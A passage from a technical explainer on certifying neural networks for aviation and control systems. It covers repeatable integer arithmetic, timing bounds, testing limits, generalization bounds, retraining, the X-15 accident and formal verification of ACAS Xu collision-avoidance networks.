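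Integer arithmetic removes the problem because integers add exactly, in any order, as long as the total fits the format. In 32-bit integers, which go up to about 2.1 billion, both versions of the 10⁸ sum give 1. To use integers, developers "quantize" the network by rounding its weights and each layer's inputs to whole numbers between −128 and 127, with a scale factor to convert them back. If the weights stay within ±127, no product of a weight and an input is larger than 16,256, and a 32-bit total can hold 131,072 such products, many more than any sum in an ordinary image network contains.

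Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra tested this on four Raspberry Pi boards with three designs of ARM processor, the family used in most phones and many embedded computers. They ran a small image-recognition network on 1,000 pictures:

| What changed | Outputs that differed, 32-bit fractions | Outputs that differed, 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|
| The board, with the same type of kernels | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
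| The kernels, on the same board | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |

Changing the kernels altered every 32-bit output but none of the predicted labels. This might affect a program that compares the score with a limit, but not one that uses only the label. Two larger integer networks, each tested on 500 pictures, also gave identical outputs on two of the processors.

The rounding has to happen before every layer. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra quantized only the network's input, the first layer's outputs became identical, but the outputs of the next layer of the same kind differed again.

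Some x86 processors are an exception. They have an instruction that adds two products in only 16 bits and caps the sum at 32,767, so 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 gives 32,767 instead of 36,900. The kernel determines which products are paired, so the order matters again. Newer Intel instructions avoid this by adding directly in 32 bits.

Converting a network to integers changes it slightly. Quantization changed the label of 2.7% of the pictures for the small network, and of 8.0% and 6.8% for the larger ones. For the small network, these were mostly pictures that the original had classified with low confidence. The changes are manageable in a safety-critical system because the same pictures changed on every processor, but engineers must test the integer version, not the original. The integer networks also ran up to five times faster.

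After a GPU has produced an output, investigators can try to reproduce its arithmetic elsewhere. Badash and colleagues fed NVIDIA's matrix units numbers chosen to reveal how they add and round. They found, for example, that one generation adds sixteen products in two groups of eight, while a later one adds all sixteen at once. Their simulator, which runs on an ordinary processor, matched the GPUs exactly on 100,000 small random multiplications. It takes 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, which is far too slow for control but acceptable for checking a disputed result. So far it covers only single multiplications, and nobody has used it to replay a whole model.

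### Variation between training runs

Repeatable inference doesn't require repeatable training. Developers can train a network ten times, get ten different networks, then freeze one and run it so that the same input always gives the same output.

Training varies much more than inference because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so small differences accumulate over thousands of steps. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that two runs with the same settings can produce meaningfully different models, and that a retrained model gets some examples wrong that it used to get right. Fixing the random seed alone does not make training repeatable. Donaghy and colleagues point out that different processors turn the same seed into different random numbers, and that the order of the training examples usually depends on how many machines share the work. When they removed these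 differences and the rounding differences for their language model, training on six machines ran at about a fifth of the normal speed.

A regulator approving a frozen network may only need the developer to store the weights and check that every vehicle has the same file. Correcting a mistake is harder in a network than in conventional code. A programmer who corrects one line of an autopilot's altitude-capture code can usually show that the rest of the autopilot is unaffected, but adding examples and retraining a network changes every weight, so the developer has to test it as a new program.

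Reproducible training helps to explain such changes. If an engineer removes ten suspect examples and retrains, any change in the network must come from the removal, not chance. But removing any ten examples could change the course of training. To tell whether the faults in the suspect examples caused the change, the engineer would have to retrain without several random sets of ten and compare the results.

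### Running time of a plain network

A bounded response time is easier to achieve with a feed-forward network than with much conventional software. The network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so there is no rare path through the code for engineers to overlook. A controller with 6 inputs, two layers of 32 units and one output needs

6 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 1 = 1,248

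multiplications. If each takes at most 20 processor cycles, including fetching the weight and adding the product, they take at most 24,960 cycles, or 0.25 milliseconds (ms) on a 100 MHz processor. The only choice that depends on the data is whether each unit's sum is above zero, and engineers can assume the slower case for every unit. *Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* (2026) describes a compiler that generates such code for small control networks. The code has one nested loop per layer, doesn't request memory while it runs, and has no other branches that depend on the data.

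Popular machine-learning software makes a network's timing hard to predict, because it often interprets a description of the network while running, manages memory as it goes and needs a full operating system. In *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020) describe a tool they wrote to convert a trained network into plain C with fixed loops. One of their example networks steers a model racing car and must produce a command every 100 ms. With fractions stored as scaled integers, they calculated a worst-case execution time of 82.83 ms on a 50 MHz processor designed for predictable timing. With ordinary floating-point numbers, whose timing is hard to analyse, the bound rose to 3,235 ms. Using integers, which also makes outputs repeatable, can therefore make it possible to prove that a network meets its deadline.

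Pearce and colleagues then timed the same network on a Raspberry Pi against TensorFlow Lite, a widely used program for small devices:

| Racing-car network, one million runs | Average | Slowest run |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Lite | 0.096 ms | 2.27 ms |
| Plain C | 0.98 ms | 1.40 ms |

TensorFlow Lite was ten times faster on average but had the slower worst case, which is the one that counts for a deadline.

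### ACETONE

*ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar generator, developed with aviation certification in mind. It turns a trained feed-forward network into C code that preserves the network's function. Engineers can trace the code back to the network's description, and an analysis tool called OTAWA can calculate its WCET. This traceability is narrower than DO-178C's, because it links each line of code to a layer of the network but not to a requirement.

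The original ACETONE uses one processor core, which can be too slow for larger networks. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, divide the work among several cores. They treat each layer as a task with a known worst-case execution time (WCET), and each data transfer between cores as a known delay. Before any code is generated, a program searches for a schedule that finishes as early as possible. Each core then runs its own fixed list of layers. A core that needs another core's result waits for a flag in shared memory that marks the data as ready.

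They tried this with an image-recognition network on four cores. Part of the network has parallel branches that different cores can run at the same time.

| Processor cycles | One core | Four cores | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated bound, whole network | 29.0 billion | 26.8 billion | 8% |
| Calculated bound, branching part | 4.81 billion | 2.60 billion | 46% |
| Measured, whole network | 2.42 billion | 2.22 billion | 8% |
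| Measured, branching part | 0.272 billion | 0.186 billion | 31% |

Four cores helped so little overall because two early layers, which have no parallel branches, account for 83% of the calculated time. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues suggest that users split such layers into branches before scheduling. Processing one picture needed more than two billion cycles, or over two seconds at a billion cycles per second. A controller with a few thousand weights is a much easier case.

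The calculated and measured figures are not comparable. OTAWA doesn't support the chip they tested, so they calculated the bounds for a different processor. They also left interference between cores out of the analysis and assumed that a safety margin would cover it. But in their measurements, interference made the layer that loads the picture take about 3.4 times as long when all four cores ran it at once. A manufacturer would have to deal with such interference under the European multicore guidance.

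### GPUs and variable workloads

A GPU can run the same layers much faster, but engineers can't easily bound how long it will take. Gauffriau and colleagues showed this in 2023 on a Jetson Xavier, an embedded computer with an NVIDIA GPU. Their code had no branches or loops that depended on the data, and three threads shared the GPU. Over ten runs, the first layer always took between 0.323 and 0.327 ms. The whole network took 24.3 ms on average, but runs ranged from 16.3 to 54.0 ms. The slowest run would have missed a 50 ms deadline, even though the average was less than half that. Ten runs can't establish a worst case, and Gauffriau and colleagues considered NVIDIA's GPUs black boxes for which they could not guarantee one.

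*MultiVic* (2025) still describes the timing of GPUs and other modern accelerators as unpredictable, because of how they schedule work and because their parts compete for shared memory. It proposes a multi-core processor designed to run neural networks with predictable timing. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues chose ordinary cores because, in their view, the aviation industry is not yet ready to fly dedicated accelerators.

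Some networks also do more computation for some inputs than for others. An early-exit network can stop after a few layers if its provisional answer looks certain enough. Engineers can still bound its running time, but they have to allow time for every layer, so the early exits save energy without allowing a shorter deadline. The network is likely to be slowest on unusual inputs, which may be the ones that arrive in an emergency.

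A language model's running time is harder to bound because the model runs once for every token, and the length of the answer isn't known in advance. Cooper and colleagues cite a study in which output length varied by up to 9,000 tokens when only the GPU type, number of GPUs or batch size changed. At 50 tokens per second, rounding errors could therefore change the running time by up to three minutes. Designers can stop the model after a fixed number of tokens, which limits the total time if the time per token is also limited. But the answer may then be incomplete, so the rest of the system needs a safe action it can take without it.

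## What is still missing when a network's output is repeatable?

The small network that sets the tank's steam valve always gives 39% when the tank is 4 °C too cold and has just warmed by 2 °C. When the tank is at 90 °C, which is 10 °C too hot, and has just cooled by 8 °C, h₁ is 0, h₂ is 14, and the network always opens the valve to 58%. This may be sensible, because a tank that cools so fast could soon drop below its target. But nobody decided that the valve should do this, and engineers will discover it only if they try that combination of inputs.

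### Requirements implied by data

With conventional aviation software, an engineer could look up the requirement to see whether 58% is a fault. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a network's intended behaviour is mostly implicit in its training examples, not written as "shall" statements. If the examples included no hot tanks that were cooling fast, the engineer has nothing to compare the 58% with. This undermines aviation's usual methods, which need explicitly specified behaviour, according to the aerospace industry study *Final Report AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020).

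Developers can still write high-level requirements for a network, such as "detect the runway from two nautical miles away", but low-level requirements are harder. The autopilot's low-level requirement for altitude capture was a formula that a programmer could copy into code, but nobody can write a comparable formula for what a runway looks like in pixels. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, observe that this is typical of tasks that need neural networks, and propose other kinds of trace.

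A network's weights don't explain why it behaves as it does. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, describe a network that finds runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft. They explain that nobody can trace the effect of one weight among millions on the output, and that the weights come from examples rather than from physics or requirements. Even in the tank network, the only explanation for the −3 in h₂ is that training ended with that value. Developers can reproduce a network if they record the data, settings and software that produced it, but those records don't tell them how it will respond to a new input.

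The problem is smaller when a network imitates an existing calculation, because engineers can run that calculation on any input to find the output the network should have produced. For example, the avionics maker Collins Aerospace trained a small network to recommend cruising altitudes in place of a slower conventional algorithm.

### Full coverage from two tests

Test coverage also loses its value. As Bezzecchi and colleagues note, every input exercises all of a network's units to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. If a programmer writes each max(0, …) in the tank network as an "if", full MC/DC takes two tests:

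| Test | h₁ | h₂ | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 °C too cold, warmed by 2 °C | 6 | 0 | 39% |
| 4 °C too hot, cooled by 2 °C | 0 | 2 | 34% |

Each unit is above zero in one test and at zero in the other. Neither test reveals the 58% command.

The network behaves differently depending on which units are above zero. For each combination, the command follows a simple formula:

| Units above zero | Command |
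|---|---|
| Neither | 30 |
| h₁ only | 30 + 3e − 1.5r |
| h₂ only | 30 + 2e − 6r |
| Both | 30 + 5e − 7.5r |

An engineer can review all four formulas, so this network is predictable. The 1,248-weight controller from the previous section has 64 such units and therefore up to 2⁶⁴ combinations, about 18 billion billion. Many of them can never occur, but the rest are still too many for anyone to review.

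### Sensitivity to small changes

Engineers could tolerate not knowing the formulas if they knew that similar inputs always get similar outputs. A Lipschitz bound expresses this. A function f has a Lipschitz bound L if, for any two inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × ‖x − y‖

Here ‖x − y‖ is the size of the difference between the inputs. For the tank, this can be the larger of the changes in e and r.

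The easiest way to find a bound for a network is to work out the most each layer can magnify a change, then multiply the results. In the tank network, a change of 1 in both inputs can alter h₁ by at most 2 + 1 = 3 and h₂ by at most 1 + 3 = 4, so the first layer magnifies a change by at most 4. The function max(0, …) never enlarges a change. The output layer can magnify a change by at most 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, so L = 4 × 3.5 = 14. If each input is wrong by up to 0.5 °C, the resulting error in the command is at most 7 percentage points.

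The exact limit, from the steepest of the four formulas, is 5 + 7.5 = 12.5, or 6.25 points. The bound is only slightly too high here, but the excess can multiply with every layer. If each of ten layers can at most triple a change, the bound is 3¹⁰ = 59,049. It then allows an input error of 0.001 to shift the output by up to 59, which is too loose to be useful for a valve that moves between 0 and 100. The real network may never come close to this, because the same change would have to be the worst case for all ten layers at once. Finding the true limit means searching through the combinations of active units, which quickly becomes impractical.

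Even the exact value of L wouldn't show where the network's response is steepest, which engineers need to know. A low value doesn't prove much either, since a network that always opened the valve to 30%, whatever its inputs, would have L = 0.

Durand and colleagues call large responses to small input changes a major failure mode of machine-learning models. Attackers can exploit this by altering an image slightly, but similar changes can also arise in normal operation. *MLEAP*, a study by Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues for the European regulator EASA, concludes that developers can usually verify a network's stability only near particular inputs, unless the network has few input variables.

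### Error rates on new inputs

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network can perform on new inputs than on its training examples. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, give a classical version. With probability above 1 − δ, the difference between the two error rates is at most

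√{[d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n}

where n is the number of training examples. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the network's design is. It is the largest number of inputs for which some choice of weights could produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers.

For networks like these, d grows at most in proportion to the number of weights, times the number of layers, times the logarithm of the number of weights. The theory leaves the constant open. If it is 1, a yes-or-no network with 1,248 weights in three layers has a d of about 26,700. With δ = 5%, the bound is:

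| Training examples | Largest possible rise in the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 73 percentage points |
| 1 million | 34 points |
| 100 million | 4.9 points |
| 3.3 billion | 1 point |

A network that gets 1% of its 100,000 training examples wrong could therefore get up to 74% of new inputs wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin. The bound is loose because it covers every set of weights the design allows, including sets that just memorize the examples. This generality also helps regulators, who don't have to trust the training software because, as Cima and colleagues point out, such bounds usually don't depend on how training found the weights.

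Researchers have found tighter bounds. Belkacem and colleagues tried several on aviation tasks, and the results were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones.

Testing the finished network on new examples needs far less data. For a network of any size, 30,000 correct answers in a row support a failure rate below one in 10,000, whereas the VC bound would need about 60 trillion training examples to limit the possible rise in the failure rate on new examples to one in 10,000.

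Both methods also assume that the examples come independently from the conditions the network will meet in service. Durand and colleagues tested their runway detector on 3,488 images from only nine flights. If haze hides the runway in one image, it probably hides it in the next, so for conditions like weather the images are closer to nine independent examples than to 3,488. The limit for the detector was one missed runway in 10,000 approaches, which real flights could hardly demonstrate. They used a simulator instead, with an algorithm that concentrates on conditions near the boundary between success and failure. In a demonstration that they deliberately stopped early, the estimated failure rate was 58 times the limit. One remedy they suggested was to use the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway.

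Neither method gives any guarantee for inputs unlike the training data. Cima and colleagues show an aircraft-detection network that labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included a type of helicopter whose rotor sits on a cone-like part. Developers can check that their data cover known conditions, such as altitude and brightness, but nobody can list everything a camera might see. A 512 by 512 pixel colour image has 786,432 numbers, and realistic images are a tiny, hard-to-describe fraction of the possible ones. Durand and colleagues reduced the risk by training on the runways of all 65 airports where the company flew.

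### Retraining and change-impact analysis

Suppose the engineers decide that 58% is wrong. In conventional code, they could add a rule that the command must not exceed 30% when the tank is more than 5 °C too hot. The rule can't affect a cold tank. Before approving the change, they would do a change-impact analysis, using the trace links to find the affected requirements, code and tests, and then repeat only the verification that covers them.

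With a network, they would add examples of hot tanks and retrain. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose retraining changes only the weight on h₂, reducing it from 2 to 0.5. Real retraining would change the other weights too.

| State of the tank | Command before | Command after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C too hot, cooled by 8 °C | 58% | 37% |
| 4 °C too cold, cooled by 2 °C | 65% | 50% |
| 4 °C too cold, warmed by 2 °C | 39% | 39% |

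The correction also weakens the heating of a cold tank that is getting colder, because h₂ contributes to both commands. The last command stays the same only because h₂ is zero there. In a large network, almost every input activates some of the units that retraining has altered, so a change-impact analysis can't show that any requirement is unaffected.

Aviation's rules for reusing earlier approvals assume that engineers can show which parts a change leaves unaffected. According to Zietsman, DO-330, the standard for software tools used in certification, has the developer of a modified tool analyse which parts of the old approval remain valid and renew the rest. For a retrained network, the developer may be unable to show that any part is unaffected.

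Developers can run the old and new networks on the same examples and examine every difference, but this covers only the examples they have. Testing version after version also makes it more likely that a bad network will pass by luck. If 20 inadequate versions each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Durand and colleagues recommend keeping the certification data from the developers and telling them only the general circumstances in which the network failed.

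Evans (2025), in *Certifying the Future*, reports on an industry panel where Durand expressed hope for periodic updates that improve safety without full recertification, but said regulators and industry still have to work out how.

### Learning in service and the X-15

Retraining on the ground at least leaves time to test the new network before use. If a network keeps learning in flight, the aircraft runs a version that nobody has verified, so Durand and colleagues exclude such learning from their method.

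Controllers that change themselves in flight are much older than today's neural networks. The X-15, an American rocket plane of the 1960s, flew from dense air to the edge of space, so the effect of its control surfaces varied greatly. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96, which adjusted its own gains. It raised a gain until the control surfaces oscillated slightly, a sign that the control loop was close to instability, and lowered the gain if the oscillation grew.

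The gain has to fall in denser air, as a simplified example shows. Suppose each correction multiplies a deviation by 1 − KB, where K is the gain and B is the effect of the control surface. With K = 0.8 and B = 1, a fifth of the deviation remains. If denser air triples B and K stays the same, the factor becomes 1 − 2.4 = −1.4. The aircraft then overshoots, and each swing is 40% larger than the last.

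On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the X-15's controls during the climb and added to pilot Michael Adams's workload. The aircraft drifted off its heading near the top of its flight, at about 266,000 feet, and went into a spin at roughly five times the speed of sound. Adams got out of the spin at around 120,000 feet but was then in an upside-down dive. A violent pitching oscillation then kept the adaptive controller from reducing its gain as the air grew denser. The aircraft broke up above 60,000 feet, killing Adams. The accident board attributed the initial loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo. The adaptive controller didn't start the emergency, but its oscillation prevented a recovery.

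The MH-96 adapted only a few gains, by a rule that engineers had written. Engineers can check a conventional gain schedule at each speed before the flight, but the MH-96's gains depended on what had happened earlier in the flight, so they would have had to check the rule for every possible history. A network that learns in service can change thousands of weights, and engineers would have to show that every set of weights it could reach is safe. In a later study for the FAA, NASA and Honeywell examined how to verify adaptive systems.

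Learning in service would also make a fleet harder to repair. Airbus could find the affected A320s by their software version, but if each aircraft learned from its own flights, every aircraft would soon have a different controller.

### The dispute over predictability

A frozen network can give the same output for the same input, although Zietsman argues that neural networks do not satisfy this assumption. Zietsman also quotes the EASA and Daedalean work as calling the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic", which makes more sense as a remark about evidence. A conventional trace connects a requirement to the code that handles every relevant input, whereas data and tests support claims such as "misses fewer than one runway in 10,000". Cima and colleagues consider statistical guarantees the basis for using machine learning in safety-critical systems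 at all. These guarantees cover unseen inputs, provided the inputs come from the right distribution. Cima and colleagues even argue that such evidence explains a network better overall than anyone can explain complex human decisions.

Engineers still largely cannot predict what a large network will do with a particular untested input. An engineer who knows that a detector misses one runway in 10,000 still doesn't know which one, and a small change to an image can sometimes change the answer. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that a network's outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable", because it responds consistently to similar inputs and in line with its training data. This is a fair description of its average behaviour under familiar conditions, but they also list unintended behaviour in unusual cases as hard to detect.

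Other engineers would judge a function by what it does, regardless of how it works inside. On a panel described by Evans, Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace said the company verifies each feature "by its behavior and its effect on system safety". Durand and colleagues likewise treat the network as a black box and compare this with how engineers qualify hardware. The approach works well for functions like the cruise-altitude adviser, which has a pilot to check its recommendations and needs only modest reliability. It doesn't work for a function that must fail no more than once in a billion hours, because no test is long enough to show that rate. For conventional software, engineers rely on reading the design instead. Nobody has measured how much reliability this adds, so we don't know exactly how much a network loses without it.

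Wes Ryan, who certified new technology at the FAA for 20 years and moderated the panel, said the challenge was to prove predictability, not performance. Ford's assurance that a frozen model gives the same output every time doesn't meet that challenge, because it covers only repeatability.

How much this matters depends partly on what could be used instead of a network. Engineers can write a readable control law for a tank or an autopilot, so a network must outperform that law by enough to justify the loss of predictability. But nobody has written readable rules that recognize a runway in a camera image as well as a network does, and the practical alternatives are other instruments or a pilot's eyes.

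## Can mathematical proof show that a network behaves as required?

For conventional software, engineers can sometimes prove that a requirement holds for every permitted input, including untested ones. Researchers have tried to do the same for neural networks for more than a decade. Their standard test case is an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

### Collision avoidance from tables

Large airliners carry TCAS, which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Its successors, the ACAS X family, should give fewer false alerts. ACAS Xa is for airliners, and ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, also advises turns.

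A computer generated the rules of ACAS X from a model of how two aircraft are likely to move and penalties for collisions and alerts, both supplied by engineers. It found the advisory with the lowest expected penalty for each situation, starting just before a possible collision and working backwards in time. Suppose an intruder will be either near or far one second from now, and the computer has already calculated an average future penalty of 40 for near and 2 for far. Each second of turning adds a penalty of 1.

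| Advisory | Chance of "near" | Chance of "far" | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep course | 50% | 50% | 20 + 1 = 21 |
| Turn left | 10% | 90% | 1 + 4 + 1.8 = 6.8 |

The computer stores both scores in a table. In flight, the aircraft only has to look them up and choose the better one.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that these tables take up hundreds of gigabytes in raw form. Even after engineers reduced the ACAS Xu table by a factor of about 180, it took up more than 2 GB, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

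Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the ACAS Xu table. Each takes five inputs: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn left or right. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that all 45 networks fit into less than 3 MB. They are research prototypes, and ACAS X in service uses tables of stored numbers instead.

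### A property and its proof

Developers had tested earlier collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give a bad answer between the tested points. Katz and colleagues set out to rule this out for ten properties. One of them is that if an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network never advises "clear of conflict". In these networks the lowest score wins, so in symbols the property is

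for every x in R: s_clear(x) > min(s_weak left(x), s_weak right(x), s_strong left(x), s_strong right(x))

where x is the five inputs, s is an advisory's score, and R is the set of head-on encounters, with a permitted range for each input. A program called a solver searches R for a counterexample, an input for which "clear" has the lowest score. If it can show that there is none, the property holds for all the infinitely many inputs in R.

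The difficulty comes from the function max(0, …) in each unit, known as a ReLU, because it follows one formula above zero and another below. An invented network with three units shows how a solver deals with this. Its inputs are the intruder's distance d in kilometres and its bearing b in degrees from the nose:

h₁ = max(0, b)

h₂ = max(0, −b)

h₃ = max(0, 5 − d)

m = h₃ − 0.15h₁ − 0.15h₂

Here m is the score for "clear" minus the score for "turn", so the network advises a turn whenever m > 0. The property to prove is that m > 0 for every distance from 1 to 3 km and every bearing from −10° to 10°.

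The solver first works out a range for each unit. Since 5 − d lies between 2 and 4, h₃ is always above zero. Both h₁ and h₂ can be anywhere from 0 to 10. Taking the worst value of each gives m = 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1, which proves nothing. But h₁ and h₂ can't both be 10, because the intruder can't be on both sides at once, and separate ranges ignore this connection. The solver therefore splits h₁ into its two cases:

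| Case | h₁ | h₂ | m | Smallest m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b ≥ 0 | b | 0 | 5 − d − 0.15b | 0.5 |
| b ≤ 0 | 0 | −b | 5 − d + 0.15b | 0.5 |

Within each case, m is linear, so its smallest value is at a corner of the region, here at 3 km and 10° to either side. That value is above zero in both cases, which proves the property. Three units have eight on-off combinations, but the solver needed only two cases because splitting h₁ into on and off also determined the state of h₂.

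If the property covered distances up to 4 km, the smallest m would be −0.5. The solver would then return d = 4 and b = 10 as a counterexample, and engineers could confirm it by running the network.

### From 2017 to 2026

An ACAS Xu network has 300 such units and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, avoids checking most of them. It extends the simplex method, the standard way to solve sets of linear inequalities. It lets units temporarily break the max(0, …) rule and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Often, splitting about a tenth of the units was enough to settle the rest.

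In 2017, Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 networks tested, taking just under eight hours in total. It took four and a half days to prove a property about distant, slower intruders for 41 networks, and it timed out on the other four.

Some of the counterexamples were as useful as the proofs. One property required that "clear" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers judged the networks' behaviour acceptable and the property too strict. Another counterexample, found after 11 hours, was an input for which a network disagreed with the table. The researchers planned to correct this by retraining.

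Solvers are now much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, gave each tool 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property. Three tools settled all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in the other 47. The best tools run on graphics processors and carry linear formulas from layer to layer instead of plain ranges, so they preserve more connections like the one between h₁ and h₂. They split units only when the resulting bounds are too loose. An AI coding agent wrote most of the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months.

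The competition also covered much larger networks:

| Task of the network | Parameters | Problems settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Recognizing traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Sorting small pictures into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
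| Sorting large pictures (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18, all proofs |

The largest network was not the hardest to verify, because difficulty depends most on how many units can switch on or off within the region that the property covers. Each VGG-16 problem concerns slight changes to one picture, in some cases to a single pixel. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) call exact verification intractable beyond a few thousand units, which is too sweeping for small regions like these. They recommend estimating the failure rate from random samples. On ACAS Xu networks, such estimates came within 1% of the exact rates and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. But sampling can miss a rare failure that a proof would rule out.

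A proof also depends on the solver being correct. Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples from eight of the 13 tools, including one from the winner, α,β-CROWN. They hope eventually to require every solver to output a proof that can be checked independently.

### NP-completeness

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer is quick to check given the right evidence. Here the evidence is a counterexample, which can be checked by running the network once. Every other problem in NP can be translated into an NP-complete problem, so a fast method for solving an NP-complete problem would solve them all. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

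The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each of several variables so that every clause in a list holds, for example "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes for this clause

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − [A + B + (1 − C)])

which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the total reaches n only if every clause holds. (Further units force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1.) A method that quickly found counterexamples in every network would therefore quickly solve every such puzzle.

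If the common belief is right, no method is fast for every network and every property, but proofs for a particular network may still be fast. The 2026 competition included 100 of these puzzles with up to 100 variables, written as networks, and four tools solved all of them. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this can reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list a network trained to withstand small changes to its pictures that classifies 84% of them correctly. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes four times larger, classifies 57% correctly.

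Nobody can guarantee in advance that a proof for a new network will finish, so a manufacturer's schedule is uncertain.

### Safety nets

The ten ACAS Xu properties cover only some situations, so a network could satisfy them all and still depart from the table elsewhere. To build a safety net, developers run the network on every entry in the table and store the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the computer checks these corrections first and uses the network only if none applies.

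Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified, open-source collision avoidance systems: HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries | 2.2 million | 36 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
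| Plain list of the best advisories, one byte each | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table at every entry. Since no entry is unseen, the generalization bounds of the previous section are unnecessary.

The saving in memory is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB or more that ACAS X needs, but HCAS and VCAS cover far fewer situations. The last row of the table, calculated from the number of entries, shows that a plain list would be smaller than either safety net. The researchers estimate that more compact storage would shrink the VCAS total to about 20 MiB. A full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion entries per network instead of 54,000, and nobody has yet shown how large its safety net would be.

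The guarantee also applies only at the table's entries. HCAS has 41 bearings for the full circle, about 9° apart, and the safety net treats an intruder at 4° as if it were at 0°, whereas the original tables interpolate between entries. An earlier study, which Christensen and colleagues describe, came closer to covering the gaps. It divided part of the ACAS Xu inputs into 304,000 boxes, used solvers to try to prove that the network agreed with the table throughout each box, and stored corrections for the boxes where the proof failed.

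### Properties for camera images

A safety net needs a table of correct answers, and nobody has one for recognizing runways. Even stating a property to prove is hard, because there is usually no precise definition of which images a camera could really produce (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*).

Researchers therefore tend to prove local robustness, which means that the network's answer for one particular picture stays the same as long as every pixel changes by less than a given amount. The VGG-16 proofs are of this kind. Such a proof for a picture of a runway in sunshine covers pictures that look almost identical to it, but not the same runway in haze. It also doesn't show that the answer is right. If the network misses the runway in the original picture, the proof shows that it misses the runway in all the similar ones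 too.

One way around this is to put an image generator in front of the network. The competition included a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera. The generator, a second network, turns the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent the surroundings, into a picture for the controller. Engineers can then write the property in terms of position and heading, and nine tools settled all 60 problems of this type. But the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

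### From the network to the aircraft

Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but the computer on board rounds them. Suppose the property of the three-unit network covered distances up to 3.4999999 km. In exact arithmetic the smallest m would be 0.0000001, so the property would hold. A computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers rounds the distance to 3.5, so m becomes 0 and the property fails. Engineers can allow for this by proving a stronger property, such as m > 0.001, and showing separately that rounding changes m by less than 0.001. Solvers round too. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that their results were therefore not strictly guaranteed.

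A proof that the network advises a turn doesn't show that the turn comes early enough or that the aircraft will miss the intruder. Katz and colleagues left that question to future work. In 2019, two of them, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, proved collision-avoidance properties for HCAS and VCAS in the closed loop, which includes both the network and the aircraft's motion.

One method for such closed-loop proofs is a barrier certificate, a function B that gives every state of the system a number. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, use three conditions:

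- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- B(next state) ≤ λB(x) for every state x that is not unsafe, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

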